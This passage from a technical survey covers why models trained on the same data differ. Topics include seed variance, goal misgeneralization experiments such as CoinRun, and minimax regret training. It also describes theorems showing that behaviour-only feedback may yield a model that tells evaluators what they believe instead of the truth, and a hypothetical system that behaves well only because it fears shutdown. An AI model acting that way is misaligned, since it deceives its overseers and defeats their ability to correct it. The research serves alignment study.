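- Until about step 16 of training, all the models gave nearly equal probability to every word, and their similarity hardly changed.
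- Until about step 256, they learned how common each word is. The frequencies are the same for every seed, so the models quickly became more alike.
- Until about step 2,000, they began to use the preceding text, and sharply diverged.
- After that they slowly became more alike again, and the larger models did so faster. The smallest ended about as far apart as they had begun.

The models' loss fell throughout, so in the third phase they became better at predicting text while becoming less like each other. This is possible because models can be partly right in many different ways. Models that matched the distribution of the training text perfectly, however, would all be identical, as Fehlauer and colleagues point out. Larger models can match it more closely, which leaves them less room to differ, and this is the simplest explanation of why they reconverge. Fehlauer and colleagues also note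 that the fourth phase starts at about the time models develop induction heads, components that let them continue a pattern from earlier in the text. They suggest that these components stabilise training, but the only evidence for this is that the two events coincide.

The models reconverged unevenly. Their predictions of common words and of function words such as "the" became similar across seeds, while their predictions of nouns, verbs and adjectives varied more. On rare words, the models ended training further apart than they started. The study covers five seeds per size and fewer than 5,000 English words and word fragments. This text came from the same source as the training text, so the study measures the differences that training leaves between models even without a shift. Those differences are mostly in predictions of what appears least often in the data.

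The run also affects behaviour that developers try to control. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) found in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* that the set of requests a safety-trained model refuses depends more on its pretraining run than on its data recipe.

### What equal loss leaves open

Models with almost the same very low loss can still differ on inputs that the training text rarely or never contains. *Position* (2024) demonstrates this with an artificial language whose strings consist of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as "aaabbb". Every training string obeys two rules: the numbers of a's and b's are equal, and the a's come first. The two rules are therefore completely correlated in the training data.

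A prompt that begins with "ba" has already broken the second rule, that every a comes before every b, but a model can still complete it with equal numbers of a's and b's. *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models* (2024) calls it rule extrapolation when a model keeps following one rule after the prompt has made another impossible to satisfy. Such prompts never occur in the training strings, so training doesn't specify whether a model should do this.

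In *Position*, small language models trained in the ordinary way completed such prompts with equal numbers 44% of the time on average, with a range of 34% to 63% across runs. The researchers then trained two more groups with an extra loss term that rewarded equal numbers after a broken prompt in one group and unequal numbers in the other. The first group kept the numbers equal 83% of the time and the second never did. Yet all three groups had about the same loss on ordinary strings, at 0.0215, 0.0199 and 0.0223.

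The extreme results show that a model's loss on ordinary strings doesn't determine how often it follows the rule, which can range from never to nearly always. But the researchers deliberately taught the two groups to behave differently, so these results don't show how much a change of seed can do. The narrower range of 34% to 63% is the evidence for the effect of chance.

*Position* also contains a proof of a more general result. It concerns in-context learning, the ability of a language model to work out a task from examples in its prompt. Let p be a model that has this ability. The proof constructs a second model q that gives every string the same probability as p, except for strings laid out as a list of examples followed by a question. On those, q shifts just enough probability from the best answer to the second-best to reverse their order. If such strings make up a share P of the training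 distribution, the divergence between the models is at most

KL(p ‖ q) ≤ P log(2 / (1 − δ))

where δ is a number that can be as small as we like. If P is one in a million, the bound is about 0.0000007, far too small to notice in a measured loss. Under the proof's assumptions P shrinks exponentially as the number of examples in the prompt grows. So for any tolerance above zero, sufficiently long prompts exist on which a model within that tolerance gives the wrong answer.

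This shows that q exists, but not that any training run would find it. Language models do learn from examples in their prompts, although their loss is never perfect. *Position* attributes this ability to inductive bias, which would have to favour models like p over the many models like q that fit the data almost as well.

### Larger models and more data

The objection that this spread is a weakness of small networks and disappears with scale is only partly right. The reconvergence of larger models suggests it, and *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the best evidence for it, but the paper also shows why it is incomplete.

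Researchers trained small language models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using hundreds of random seeds, and tested them on 40-digit numbers. The single-layer models were all perfect on sums of the training lengths but failed the longer ones. Somewhat larger models split into two groups, one that could do the longer sums and one that mostly couldn't. As model size increased further, the share of successful runs rose until most succeeded.

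If a share q of runs succeeds, the variance between runs is roughly q(1 − q), which is greatest when half the runs succeed and zero when all or none do. Making the models larger therefore first increased the variance and then reduced it. The split between successful and failed runs remained when Zhao and colleagues scored the models by their loss, so it was not caused by marking answers simply right or wrong.

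They found something similar in Qwen2.5, a family of language models from China. To imitate separate training runs with less compute, they replaced the last layers with random weights and retrained 80 copies on news text mixed with exam questions. When exam questions made up 10% of the mixture, the copies with 0.5 billion weights split into a group that could answer in the required multiple-choice format and a group that could not. All the copies with 1.5 billion weights could do so. But the larger model split in the same way when the mixture contained a smaller share of exam questions, so scale only lowered the share at which chance decided the outcome.

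Other evidence on size is mixed. D'Amour and colleagues found that BiT varied less than ResNet-50 on pixelated pictures, but more on pictures with altered contrast and on ObjectNet. Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, found that the randomness of fine-tuning affected individual answers more in larger versions of BERT. This may be partly because the largest version is hard to train. Jordan estimated that, on one task, real variation between runs was ten times as large for BERT-Large as for BERT-Base, and treats this as a case of unstable training. In image generators, *The FID Lottery* (2026) reports a spread between seeds of about 1% to 2% of the average score at every model size and training length tested. The score measures how closely generated pictures resemble real ones. This result does not involve a shift, but it suggests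 that the effects of randomness in training need not shrink as models grow.

Researchers have compared only a few seeds for language models with more than a billion weights. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) describes eight runs of a model with 1.3 billion weights, whose accuracy on several common tests varied greatly while their average success at predicting text was relatively stable. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three runs with 3 billion weights had average scores between 54.0% and 54.5% on a set of ordinary tasks, but differed by 1.6 points on a test of grammar. The paper was measuring the effect of an extra stage of training, which ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points on the grammar test depending on the seed, so a researcher with only one run could have concluded that the extra stage did harm or that it helped. Training was too expensive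 for the researchers to repeat most of their other experiments, and training a model with a trillion weights would cost far more.

Like larger models, more data can help. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) found that language models fine-tuned on larger datasets tended to agree more across seeds, though the correlation was moderate (0.41) and there were exceptions.

Additional data can rule out hypotheses if it includes conflict cases, but training a larger network on the old data rules out none. Even if large networks trained from different seeds all gave the same answer for a cow on sand, the data would still allow other answers, as it did for the agents that ran past the coin.

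## When different behaviour amounts to a different goal

The copies of BERT and the image classifiers produced different outputs after a shift, but premise 2 of the argument for arbitrariness also requires different goals.

For different behaviour to amount to a different goal, the agent must also remain competent in the new situation. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, studied an agent that moves through a simulated landscape and earns reward for visiting coloured spheres in an order that changes from one episode to the next. During training, a bot that knew the order often accompanied the agent, which learned to follow it. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map. When they instead swapped the bot for one that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully past every obstacle. It collected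 one penalty after another and scored far worse than an agent moving at random, although its inputs included the rewards it was receiving.

The agent generalized badly in both cases, but it still seemed to be pursuing something only with the misleading bot. That case is an example of goal misgeneralization, in which a system stays capable after a shift but pursues a goal other than the intended one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term more loosely, for a model that draws incorrect general lessons from its training data, which would also cover the copies of BERT. Applying the stricter definition requires some way to tell when a system is pursuing a goal.

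### Agents and devices

Langosco and colleagues, who ran the coin experiment, use a test from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018). The test compares a "device" description of a system, which lists the output for each input, with an "agent" description, which names something the system optimizes. It then uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each description from the system's behaviour alone.

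Let τ be a trajectory, the record of what a system did in one episode. Let p(τ | R) be the probability that a system pursuing the reward function R would produce τ, and p(τ | d) the probability that the device d would. Each R and each d also has a prior weight η. The two descriptions then give τ these probabilities:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d)

Langosco and colleagues say that a policy (a rule for choosing actions) undergoes goal misgeneralization if, after a shift, it earns low reward and p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ) on average over its trajectories. We can also use Bayes' rule to infer which goal R the policy is pursuing, since the probability of R given τ is proportional to p(τ | R) η(R).

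The agent description is preferable to a table of moves when it needs fewer separate assumptions to predict the behaviour. On a grid of 400 squares, specifying one square as the goal divides the description's prior weight by 400, but it then predicts nearly every step from any starting point. In a table of moves, each entry has to be specified correctly on its own.

Langosco and colleagues checked the definition on a grid of this size, using paths generated by a script. Lower numbers in the middle columns mean a better fit.

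| Path | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | Probability of "agent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes straight to the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Wanders at random until it meets a memorized route | 72 | 69 | 0.07 |
| Goes straight to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The definition classifies these clear cases correctly, but it is hard to apply to anything larger because the sums quickly become intractable and nobody knows what prior to put on goals. For their video-game agents, Langosco and colleagues instead watched the behaviour and proposed a goal that would explain it.

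### Capability and consistency with a goal

Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization without probabilities, and without assuming reinforcement learning. On their definition, a model is capable of a task in some setting if someone could quickly tune it to do the task well there, compared with training a model from scratch. Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if it already does the corresponding task well with no tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs when, after a shift,

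- the model is capable of the intended goal,
- its behaviour is not consistent with that goal, and
- its behaviour is consistent with some other goal.

The definition does not require the model to represent a goal internally or to want anything. Shah and colleagues illustrate this with a flight-booking assistant that consists of three weights, one each for a flight's cost, its number of stops and whether it flies at night. The assistant learns from two occasions on which a customer, Alice, took the only non-stop flight on offer, which happened to be at night. Her real preferences are (−1, −5, −3), so she dislikes all three features, and stops most of all. But the weights (1, −5, 2) explain both choices equally well. An assistant with those weights favours expensive night flights, and from the next list it books the flight Alice would like least.

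They also found an example in Gopher, a language model with 280 billion weights. They gave it a prompt with ten worked algebra problems, each containing two unknowns whose values the model had to ask for. When they then asked it to evaluate 6 + 2, it responded, "What's 6?" Its behaviour was consistent with the goal of asking at least one question before answering.

The two definitions give different results when an agent could not have achieved the intended goal. Suppose someone moves the coin to a ledge higher than the agent can jump, and the agent runs past it to the end of the level. The agent earns no reward and its behaviour is goal-directed, so Langosco and colleagues' definition counts this as goal misgeneralization. Shah and colleagues would call it a failure of capability. Their condition seems right, since the agent would have missed that coin whatever its goal was.

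In another respect their definition is very broad. They say a classifier that labels any animal in snow a wolf has the goal of detecting snow. By the same reasoning, almost any shortcut that a network follows competently counts as a goal.

### A thermostat-like policy

Under both definitions, very simple systems can count as having goals. An example is a policy that turns a heater on when a thermometer reads below 20 degrees and off otherwise.

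Under the test that Langosco and colleagues use, whether a policy counts as an agent or a device depends on how we describe its inputs. Suppose the only inputs are "cold" and "warm". Four tables can assign "on" or "off" to each input, so if we weight them equally, the correct table has a prior of 1/4. Suppose also that there are 40 possible target temperatures, each with a prior of 1/40. If the correct table and the correct target both predict the behaviour perfectly, p_dev is 1/4 and p_agt is 1/40, so the policy counts as a device.

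If the table instead has a separate entry for each of 40 thermometer readings, a trajectory that covers k different readings, including those on either side of the threshold, requires k correct entries, so p_dev is 2⁻ᵏ. Only one target fits, so p_agt is still 1/40. Once the trajectory covers six readings, p_dev is at most 1/64, which is less than p_agt, so the same policy is an agent. The first description favoured the device partly because "cold" and "warm" were already defined by the target temperature.

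*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that this problem applies to nearly all systems with inputs and outputs, since whether they are meaningfully goal-directed depends on an arbitrary choice of reference point. Orseau, McGill and Legg call the probability in their own test subjective.

Suppose the developers wanted a warm room, and the sun begins to shine on the thermometer. The heater stays off and the room gets cold while the thermometer stays at 20 degrees, which is consistent with the goal of keeping the thermometer at 20. If the sun always adds five degrees, raising the threshold to 25 fixes the problem. The policy is therefore still capable of warming the room, and the case is goal misgeneralization under Shah and colleagues' definition. If the sun's effect changes from hour to hour, no single threshold will work, and the case is a failure of capability.

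By these definitions, a thermostat can have the wrong goal. This is acceptable as long as having the wrong goal means only that the system competently brings about one thing when its developers wanted another. That is enough for premise 2, but a fear that AI systems will plan against their developers needs evidence of much more than that.

### The first demonstrations

Langosco and colleagues gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. They adapted games from Procgen, a collection of games with automatically generated levels, and typically trained each agent on 100,000 levels so that it could not succeed by memorizing a few routes. They report that the behaviour was consistent across several seeds in each experiment but give no figures for individual seeds.

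In CoinRun, where the coin is usually at the right-hand end of the level, placing it randomly in just 2% of training levels made agents much better at pursuing it, and more random placement helped further. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten seeds and found that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to collect it wherever it was.

Both goals fit the original levels, and these results show that networks of this kind can learn either, which premise 2 requires. But the original process consistently led to the same proxy goal, so the experiment doesn't show that changing the seed can produce a different goal.

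It is less clear whether agents trained on the original levels ignored the coin completely. In Shah and colleagues' replication, such agents scored almost the same when the coin was invisible, which suggests they collected coins only by bumping into them. But Langosco and colleagues' agents missed the coin somewhat less often than an agent that could not see it would have.

The other experiments used different proxies. In one, an agent had to reach cheese in a maze, and the cheese was always in the top right-hand corner during training. When the researchers then moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner. They also trained agents with the cheese at varying positions near the corner, so that the corner was an imperfect guide to the reward. The agents kept relying on location until the region containing the cheese was quite large.

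In a second maze experiment, the agent was trained to reach a yellow diagonal line at a random position, so it could not rely on location. The test mazes contained a yellow gem and a red line. The agent went to the gem 89% of the time (n = 102, excluding cases where it had to cross the red line to reach the gem). It had generalized by colour rather than shape because of its inductive bias. Nothing in the training shows that this was a mistake, so it is goal misgeneralization only if the developers wanted the agent to seek lines rather than yellow things.

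In the keys-and-chests game, an agent collects keys and uses one to open each chest. It is rewarded only for opening chests. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so keys were scarce and nearly every one was useful. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many it was carrying. Collecting keys, the proxy, was a means to the intended goal of opening chests.

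The last experiment examined the internals of the CoinRun agent. The agent was trained using an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow from the current situation. Training makes the actor more likely to choose moves that lead to more reward than the critic estimated. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic's estimates were far higher near the end of a level than anywhere else, and that they did not change noticeably when a coin was visible.

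They then made the wall at the end of the level permeable. The critic's estimate peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall, so an agent that shared the critic's proxy would have stopped there. Instead, every time the agent reached the wall (n = 114), it went through and kept moving right. The agent and critic shared most of their network and trained on the same levels, but the agent had learned the proxy "move right" and the critic "move to the wall". Inferring the agent's goal from its critic would therefore have led to a wrong prediction of its behaviour.

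Researchers built all these games, and many of Shah and colleagues' examples, to produce the failure. These cases show that goal misgeneralization can happen but give little evidence of how often it does.

### Whether talk of goals adds anything

A sceptic might say that "the agent's goal is the end of the level" only restates the fact that the agent runs there wherever the coin is. If we infer a goal from the training levels alone, many goals fit, and they predict different behaviour after the shift. If we infer it from behaviour in every possible situation, we already know what the agent will do, and some goal will always fit, even if it is only the goal of doing whatever this policy does. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) concludes that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively, either from behaviour or from a system's internal workings.

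One reply is that a goal inferred from some conflict cases is a hypothesis about others, and it can turn out to be wrong. "Move right" and "move to the wall" explained the runs past the coin equally well, but they made different predictions about the permeable wall, a kind the agent had never met. We could not have predicted its behaviour there from a list of what it had done on earlier levels. An inferred goal also predicts an outcome without specifying the moves. For example, an agent whose goal is the end of the level should find a way round a new obstacle.

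The sceptic can correctly answer that "it will keep moving right wherever there is room" makes the same prediction without mentioning goals. Some researchers now describe the problem in similar terms. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats it as predicting an agent's behaviour in new environments from how it was trained, and tests agents from over 100 training pipelines in more than 250 shifted environments each.

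We can therefore do without the word "goal", but we still need to distinguish an agent that breaks down after a shift from one that stays capable. Langosco and colleagues point out that an incompetent agent can do harm only by accident, whereas a capable agent with the wrong goal can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad states. For example, the agent that followed the misleading bot did worse than chance because it was good at following.

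### Average reward and worst-case regret

Displacing the coin in 2% of training levels can change what an agent pursues. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) shows that how many such levels are enough depends on what training maximizes.

Let V(π; Λ) be the average reward under the true goal that a policy π earns on levels drawn from a distribution Λ, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal there for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. It is C-distinguishing if some policy that is optimal there for the proxy goal earns a true reward more than C below the best possible. The two goals therefore conflict on C-distinguishing levels. These levels make up a share α of the training distribution and a larger share β of the deployment distribution, and all other levels are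 non-distinguishing.

Their first theorem concerns ordinary training, where the objective is to maximize average reward. Since training is never perfect, suppose it may return any policy whose average reward is within ε of the best. If α ≤ ε, one of these policies is optimal for the proxy goal in deployment and falls more than βC short of the best true reward there.

To prove it, take a policy that always pursues the proxy, and does so in the most harmful way wherever the level is distinguishing. On non-distinguishing levels it loses nothing. On each of the others it loses at most 1, and these are a share α of the total, so

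V(π; Train) ≥ max V(·; Train) − α ≥ max V(·; Train) − ε

In deployment the policy loses more than C on a share β of levels, which gives the shortfall of βC. For example, let α and ε both be 0.01, β be 1 and C be 0.5. A policy within 0.01 of the best possible score in training can lose more than 0.5 in deployment. If α is zero, even perfect training can produce a policy that pursues the proxy, as in the original coin levels. The theorem shows only that training may return such a policy. Whether it does depends on inductive bias, which the theorem does not cover.

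The second theorem concerns a different objective. The expected regret of a policy is the difference between the best possible average reward and what the policy earns:

G(π; Λ) = max V(·; Λ) − V(π; Λ)

Minimax expected regret training looks for the policy whose regret is smallest on the distribution of levels that is worst for it. Suppose it returns a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum. Then, for any proxy goal and any values of α and β,

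V(π; Deploy) ≥ max V(·; Deploy) − ε

The proof starts from the fact that the policy's input identifies the level it is in. Some policy is therefore optimal on every level and has zero regret on every distribution. This makes the smallest possible worst-case regret zero, and the trained policy's is at most ε. The worst case covers the deployment distribution, so the trained policy's regret there is also at most ε.

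A search for the worst case will find a rare conflict case that an average hides. But the theorem assumes that the search can reach every level that matters in deployment, and that the reward is correct on those levels. The guarantee does not apply if developers cannot produce the conflict cases before deployment or don't know what to reward in them. Another approach, also tried on CoinRun, is to keep several hypotheses about the reward.

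Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested both kinds of training on three grid games: cheese in the corner of a maze, cheese on a dish, and keys and chests. They set α, the share of distinguishing levels, to zero and to values from one in 100,000 to one in ten. With ordinary training on a fixed mixture, agents pursued the proxy unless distinguishing levels made up about 10% of the total in the corner and keys games, or about 1% in the dish game. The small share that worked well in CoinRun is therefore not enough in every game.

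The methods used for the minimax objective have a second algorithm that stores levels where the agent's estimated regret is high and trains the agent on them. In the cheese-in-the-corner game, all of these methods led to the true goal when only 1% of levels were distinguishing. The most advanced method, ACCEL, also makes altered copies of stored levels. When it could use the exact best score for each level, it avoided goal misgeneralization in all three games at every share of distinguishing levels above zero. With no distinguishing levels, it succeeded only if its alterations could create some.

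In practice nobody knows the best possible score on a level, so the methods must estimate it, for instance from the agent's highest score there so far. In keys and chests this estimate was so inaccurate that ACCEL did worse than ordinary training. The distinguishing levels had few chests and agents rarely scored well on them by luck, so ACCEL underestimated their regret.

### Feedback that depends only on behaviour

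Minimax training needs a correct reward in the conflict cases, but sometimes nobody can provide one because people cannot judge those cases. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) study this problem for an AI system that answers questions in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call an answer honest if it gives the value that the system considers most probable.

In one example, a system learns to say whether code is correct, and a human engineer marks its answers. If every mark in training is right, the goals "say whether the code is correct" and "say what the engineer would conclude" earn the same reward throughout. But they lead to different answers when the code has faults too subtle for the engineer to find.

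Friedl and colleagues give two definitions for the general case. Let S be the set of distributions used in training, U the training objective and Ũ another objective.

- The training environment is ambiguous between U and Ũ if, on every distribution in S, the two objectives have the same set of optimal policies.
- Ũ substantially diverges from U if there is some distribution on which every policy that is optimal for Ũ does very badly by U.

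They call an agent robustly capable on S if it acts optimally on every distribution in S. Their lemma concerns a training strategy that may output any agent that is robustly capable on S, as judged by U. If the environment is ambiguous between U and a substantially divergent Ũ, the strategy may output an agent that pursues Ũ on new distributions.

The proof starts from an agent that is optimal for Ũ on every distribution. Because the environment is ambiguous, this agent is also optimal for U on all of S, so training may output it. Because Ũ diverges from U, the agent does very badly by U on some distribution outside S.

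The theorem about honesty applies this lemma to an evaluator that makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. U rewards true answers, and Ũ rewards answers that match the evaluator's opinion. They have the same optimal policies in training but differ where the evaluator makes mistakes, so training may produce a system that predicts the evaluator's opinion instead of an honest system. If the evaluator already makes mistakes in training and the system can learn to predict them, every robustly capable agent gives the evaluator's wrong answers, because training rewards them.

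Shah and colleagues describe an extreme case of the same ambiguity. They imagine two systems that act identically in training. One does what its designers intended, while the other has a different goal but knows that its developers may shut it down if it misbehaves. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that good behaviour therefore becomes weaker evidence of alignment as systems become more capable. It also describes the existing evidence of deliberate scheming as limited and often anecdotal.

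Friedl and colleagues summarise their result as showing that no training strategy whose feedback depends only on behaviour can produce an honest agent with certainty. The theorem itself also requires the strategy to be indifferent between robustly capable agents. They call a strategy indifferent between two agents if it may output either "for all the developers know". The condition therefore depends on the developers' knowledge as well as the training process. A process that produced an honest agent from every seed would still count as indifferent if its developers had no grounds for ruling out a dishonest one.

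For this reason, the theorem doesn't establish how likely a dishonest agent is. Developers could also avoid its conclusion by basing feedback on the system's internal workings as well as its answers, which Friedl and colleagues suggest as future work. Or they could learn enough about the inductive bias of their training process to show that it favours honest agents over equally capable agents that predict the evaluator.

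## Inductive bias and how it selects an extension

Premise 3 of the argument for arbitrariness is that inductive bias selects among the extensions that fit the data. Whether this is true depends on where the bias comes from and how strong it is.

Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, describe inductive biases as assumptions about the target function that a learning algorithm encodes in its design. Nobody need ever have held these assumptions. A developer may choose a design because it runs quickly, and it will still make some functions more likely than others. The sources of inductive bias include:

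- The architecture, which determines what functions a network can compute and how many settings of the weights produce each one.
- The starting weights. Where training ends depends partly on where it begins. The range from which developers draw the weights is part of the bias, but the particular draw is luck.
- The optimizer, the rule that turns information about the loss into changes of the weights.
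- The order of the data. A developer who sorts the examples from easy to hard introduces a bias, while one who shuffles them leaves the order to the seed.
- The encoding of the features, meaning the numbers that represent each input, such as the units of a measurement or the way a text is split into pieces.

### A linear model worked in full

We can calculate the effect of each of these in a very simple model. Let the first feature, x₁, stand for the animal (s for a cow, −s for a camel) and the second, x₂, for the background (1 for grass, −1 for sand), where s is a positive number. The model has two weights and gives the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, which we read as "cow" if positive and "camel" if negative. The training data consists of (s, 1) with label +1 and (−s, −1) with label −1, so animal and background are perfectly correlated.

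The architecture already rules out two of the four functions that fit the cow and camel pictures. Reversing the signs of both features always reverses the score, so the model must give opposite answers for a cow on sand and a camel on grass. AND and OR give the same answer for both, so the two remaining functions are the one that classifies by animal and the one that classifies by background.

Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes the weights in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. The squared loss is the same for both examples, (sw₁ + w₂ − 1)², and its gradient is

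2(sw₁ + w₂ − 1) · (s, 1)

Every step therefore moves the weights along the direction (s, 1), whichever example comes first, so the order of the data makes no difference here. From starting weights (a, b), training arrives at (a + cs, b + c) for some number c. If the steps are small enough, it stops when the loss is zero, which requires sw₁ + w₂ = 1 and so

c = (1 − sa − b) / (1 + s²)

The conflict case is a cow on sand, (s, −1). Its score is sw₁ − w₂, and substituting the final weights gives

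score = [s² − 1 + 2s(a − sb)] / (1 + s²)

A positive score means that the model goes by the animal, and a negative one that it goes by the background.

| s | Score for a cow on sand | Result with small starting weights |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 + 0.8(a − 2b) | Animal |
| 1 | a − b | Whichever weight started larger |
| ½ | −0.6 + 0.8(a − b/2) | Background |

With s = 2, the model classifies by the animal whenever both starting weights are smaller than 0.25 in size, so every seed gives the same answer. With s = 1, the answer depends on the seed. If a and b come from the same distribution, q(x), the share of seeds whose model answers "cow", is one half. Between these cases, the bias is only a tendency. With s = 1.1 and normally distributed starting weights with a standard deviation of 0.1, about 74% of seeds produce a model that classifies by the animal.

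This happens because training makes a feature with larger values contribute a larger share of the score. When s = 2, each step changes w₁ twice as much as w₂, and the model then multiplies w₁ by a number twice as large. When both weights start at zero, the animal contributes 0.8 of the score on a training example after training, and the background contributes 0.2.

But s depends on the unit used to measure the first feature. If a developer records that feature in units half as large, s goes from 1 to 2, and a choice that depended on the seed becomes a systematic preference for the animal, even though the cows, grass and labels are the same. Developers often rescale their features to a common size, which here would set s to 1 and make the choice depend on the seed again.

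The optimizer can matter as well. Suppose s = 2 and the starting weights are (−0.2, 0.2). Gradient descent and an optimizer that changes both weights by equal amounts at every step both fit the training data perfectly, but they classify a cow on sand differently. Gradient descent ends at (0.28, 0.44) and gives it a score of 0.12, so the animal determines the classification. The other optimizer ends at (0.2, 0.6) and gives it a score of −0.2, so the background determines the classification.

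### Simplicity bias

No such formula exists for a deep network, but researchers have found that many deep networks show simplicity bias, a tendency to fit training data with simple functions. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) describes it as one form of inductive bias, which networks show even before training.

*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) explains the tendency by the parameter-function map, which assigns to each setting of the weights the function the network computes. Many settings can produce the same function, and some functions have far more settings than others. Let P(f) be the probability that random weights produce the function f.

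They estimated P(f) for a small network with seven binary inputs and one binary output. There are 2⁷ = 128 possible inputs and therefore 2¹²⁸ functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. If all were equally likely, ten billion random draws would almost certainly never produce the same function twice. But some functions came up repeatedly, and a curve fitted to the frequencies suggests that P(f) varies by 39 orders of magnitude.

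All the frequent functions were simple, in the sense that a compression program could shorten the list of their 128 outputs considerably. A function that always outputs 0 compresses well, for example, and a random list of outputs does not. This agrees with a bound from algorithmic information theory:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

Here K(f) estimates the length of the shortest program that produces f, and a and b are constants that don't depend on f (and are unrelated to the starting weights above). The bound limits how probable a complex function can be. It doesn't prove that a network is biased, since it would also hold if all functions were equally improbable.

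To connect this with training, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, treat P(f) as a prior probability. By Bayes' rule, if f fits every example in the training set S, then

P(f | S) = P(f) / P(S)

and otherwise its probability is zero. The data eliminate the functions that don't fit and leave the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged. If f is a thousand times as probable as g before training and both fit, f is still a thousand times as probable afterwards. This assumes that training picks among the weights that fit roughly as random sampling would. Mingard and colleagues cite earlier work that found this to be approximately true for many datasets and architectures.

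In one experiment, networks trained on 64 of the 128 inputs were tested on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit such a training set. A learner that chose among these functions with equal probability did no better than guessing on the test inputs. The networks did well when the target function was simple, but they also did poorly when it was very complex.

Mingard and colleagues then weakened the bias by drawing larger starting weights for a type of network that is sensitive to their size, and it did worse on simple targets. Even this network produced the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times as often as the average function, but that was not enough to offset the greater number of complex functions. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, so if P(f) falls as 2^(−K), the network is about equally likely to produce a function of any complexity. If P(f) falls more slowly,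 the network is more likely to produce a complex function.

Simplicity doesn't always distinguish between hypotheses. When the inputs are two binary features, "animal" and "background" are equally simple, since each copies one feature. In a photograph, a network can detect grass from the average colour of the pixels, while the outline of a cow takes many more steps to compute, so a simplicity bias would favour the background. If another program had already outlined the animals, the same bias might favour the animal. Which hypothesis the bias favours therefore depends on how the picture is encoded, just as it depends on the unit of measurement in the linear model and on the speaker's vocabulary in Goodman's puzzle about "green" and "grue".

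### When a simpler solution beats a more accurate one

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, gives a formula for the trade-off between simplicity and accuracy. Most of its results concern Bayesian inference, in which each example shifts probability between possible settings of the weights, rather than ordinary training, which adjusts the weights gradually.

Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, apply it to two competing solutions u and v, each with a surrounding region of weight space, U and V. Let ℓ be the average loss of a solution on n examples. Let λ be its local learning coefficient, a measure of complexity that is low when the loss stays low over a broad region around the solution. If we leave out smaller terms, then for large n

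log [p(U) / p(V)] ≈ n[ℓ(v) − ℓ(u)] + [λ(v) − λ(u)] log n

The first term favours the more accurate solution and grows in proportion to n, while the second favours the simpler one and grows only with the logarithm of n. Suppose u is simpler, with a λ lower by 10, but has a loss higher by 0.01. With 1,000 examples the two terms are −10 and +69, so the simpler solution is overwhelmingly more probable. The terms cancel at about 9,100 examples, and with 20,000 the more accurate solution is overwhelmingly more probable.

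Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues are concerned that u might be a simple but misaligned solution and v the complex one that developers intended. Human values involve many exceptions and fine distinctions, and a rule that ignores most of them could be much simpler and nearly as accurate. Training might then settle on the simple rule even though unlimited data would single out the intended one.

When training is underspecified, so that u and v fit equally well, the first term vanishes and the odds in favour of the simpler solution are roughly n raised to the power λ(v) − λ(u). If the difference is 1, the odds are about a thousand to one after 1,000 examples and a million to one after a million, so more data of the same kind strengthens the preference. In the linear model above, however, λ is ½ for every pair of weights that fits, so the theory gives no reason to expect the model to rely on the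 animal rather than the background.

It is uncertain how far this carries over to ordinary training. As evidence that it does, Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite an experiment by Carroll and colleagues with transformers, the type of network behind most language models. The networks first approached a simpler, better solution that generalised, then later moved to a more complex one that memorised the training tasks, much as the formula predicts as n grows.

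### Networks without a simplicity bias

In *Neural Redshift*, Teney and colleagues argue that simplicity bias is not inherent to neural networks. They measured the complexity of the functions that untrained networks compute when given random weights. Complexity depended heavily on the activation function, which each unit applies to its total input before passing on the result. With the common ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, almost every network computed a simple function. With sine, Gaussian and tanh functions, complexity rose steeply as the networks got deeper or their weights got larger. Connections that let a signal skip a layer favoured simple functions, while multiplying signals together favoured complex ones. The number of units in a layer made no difference.

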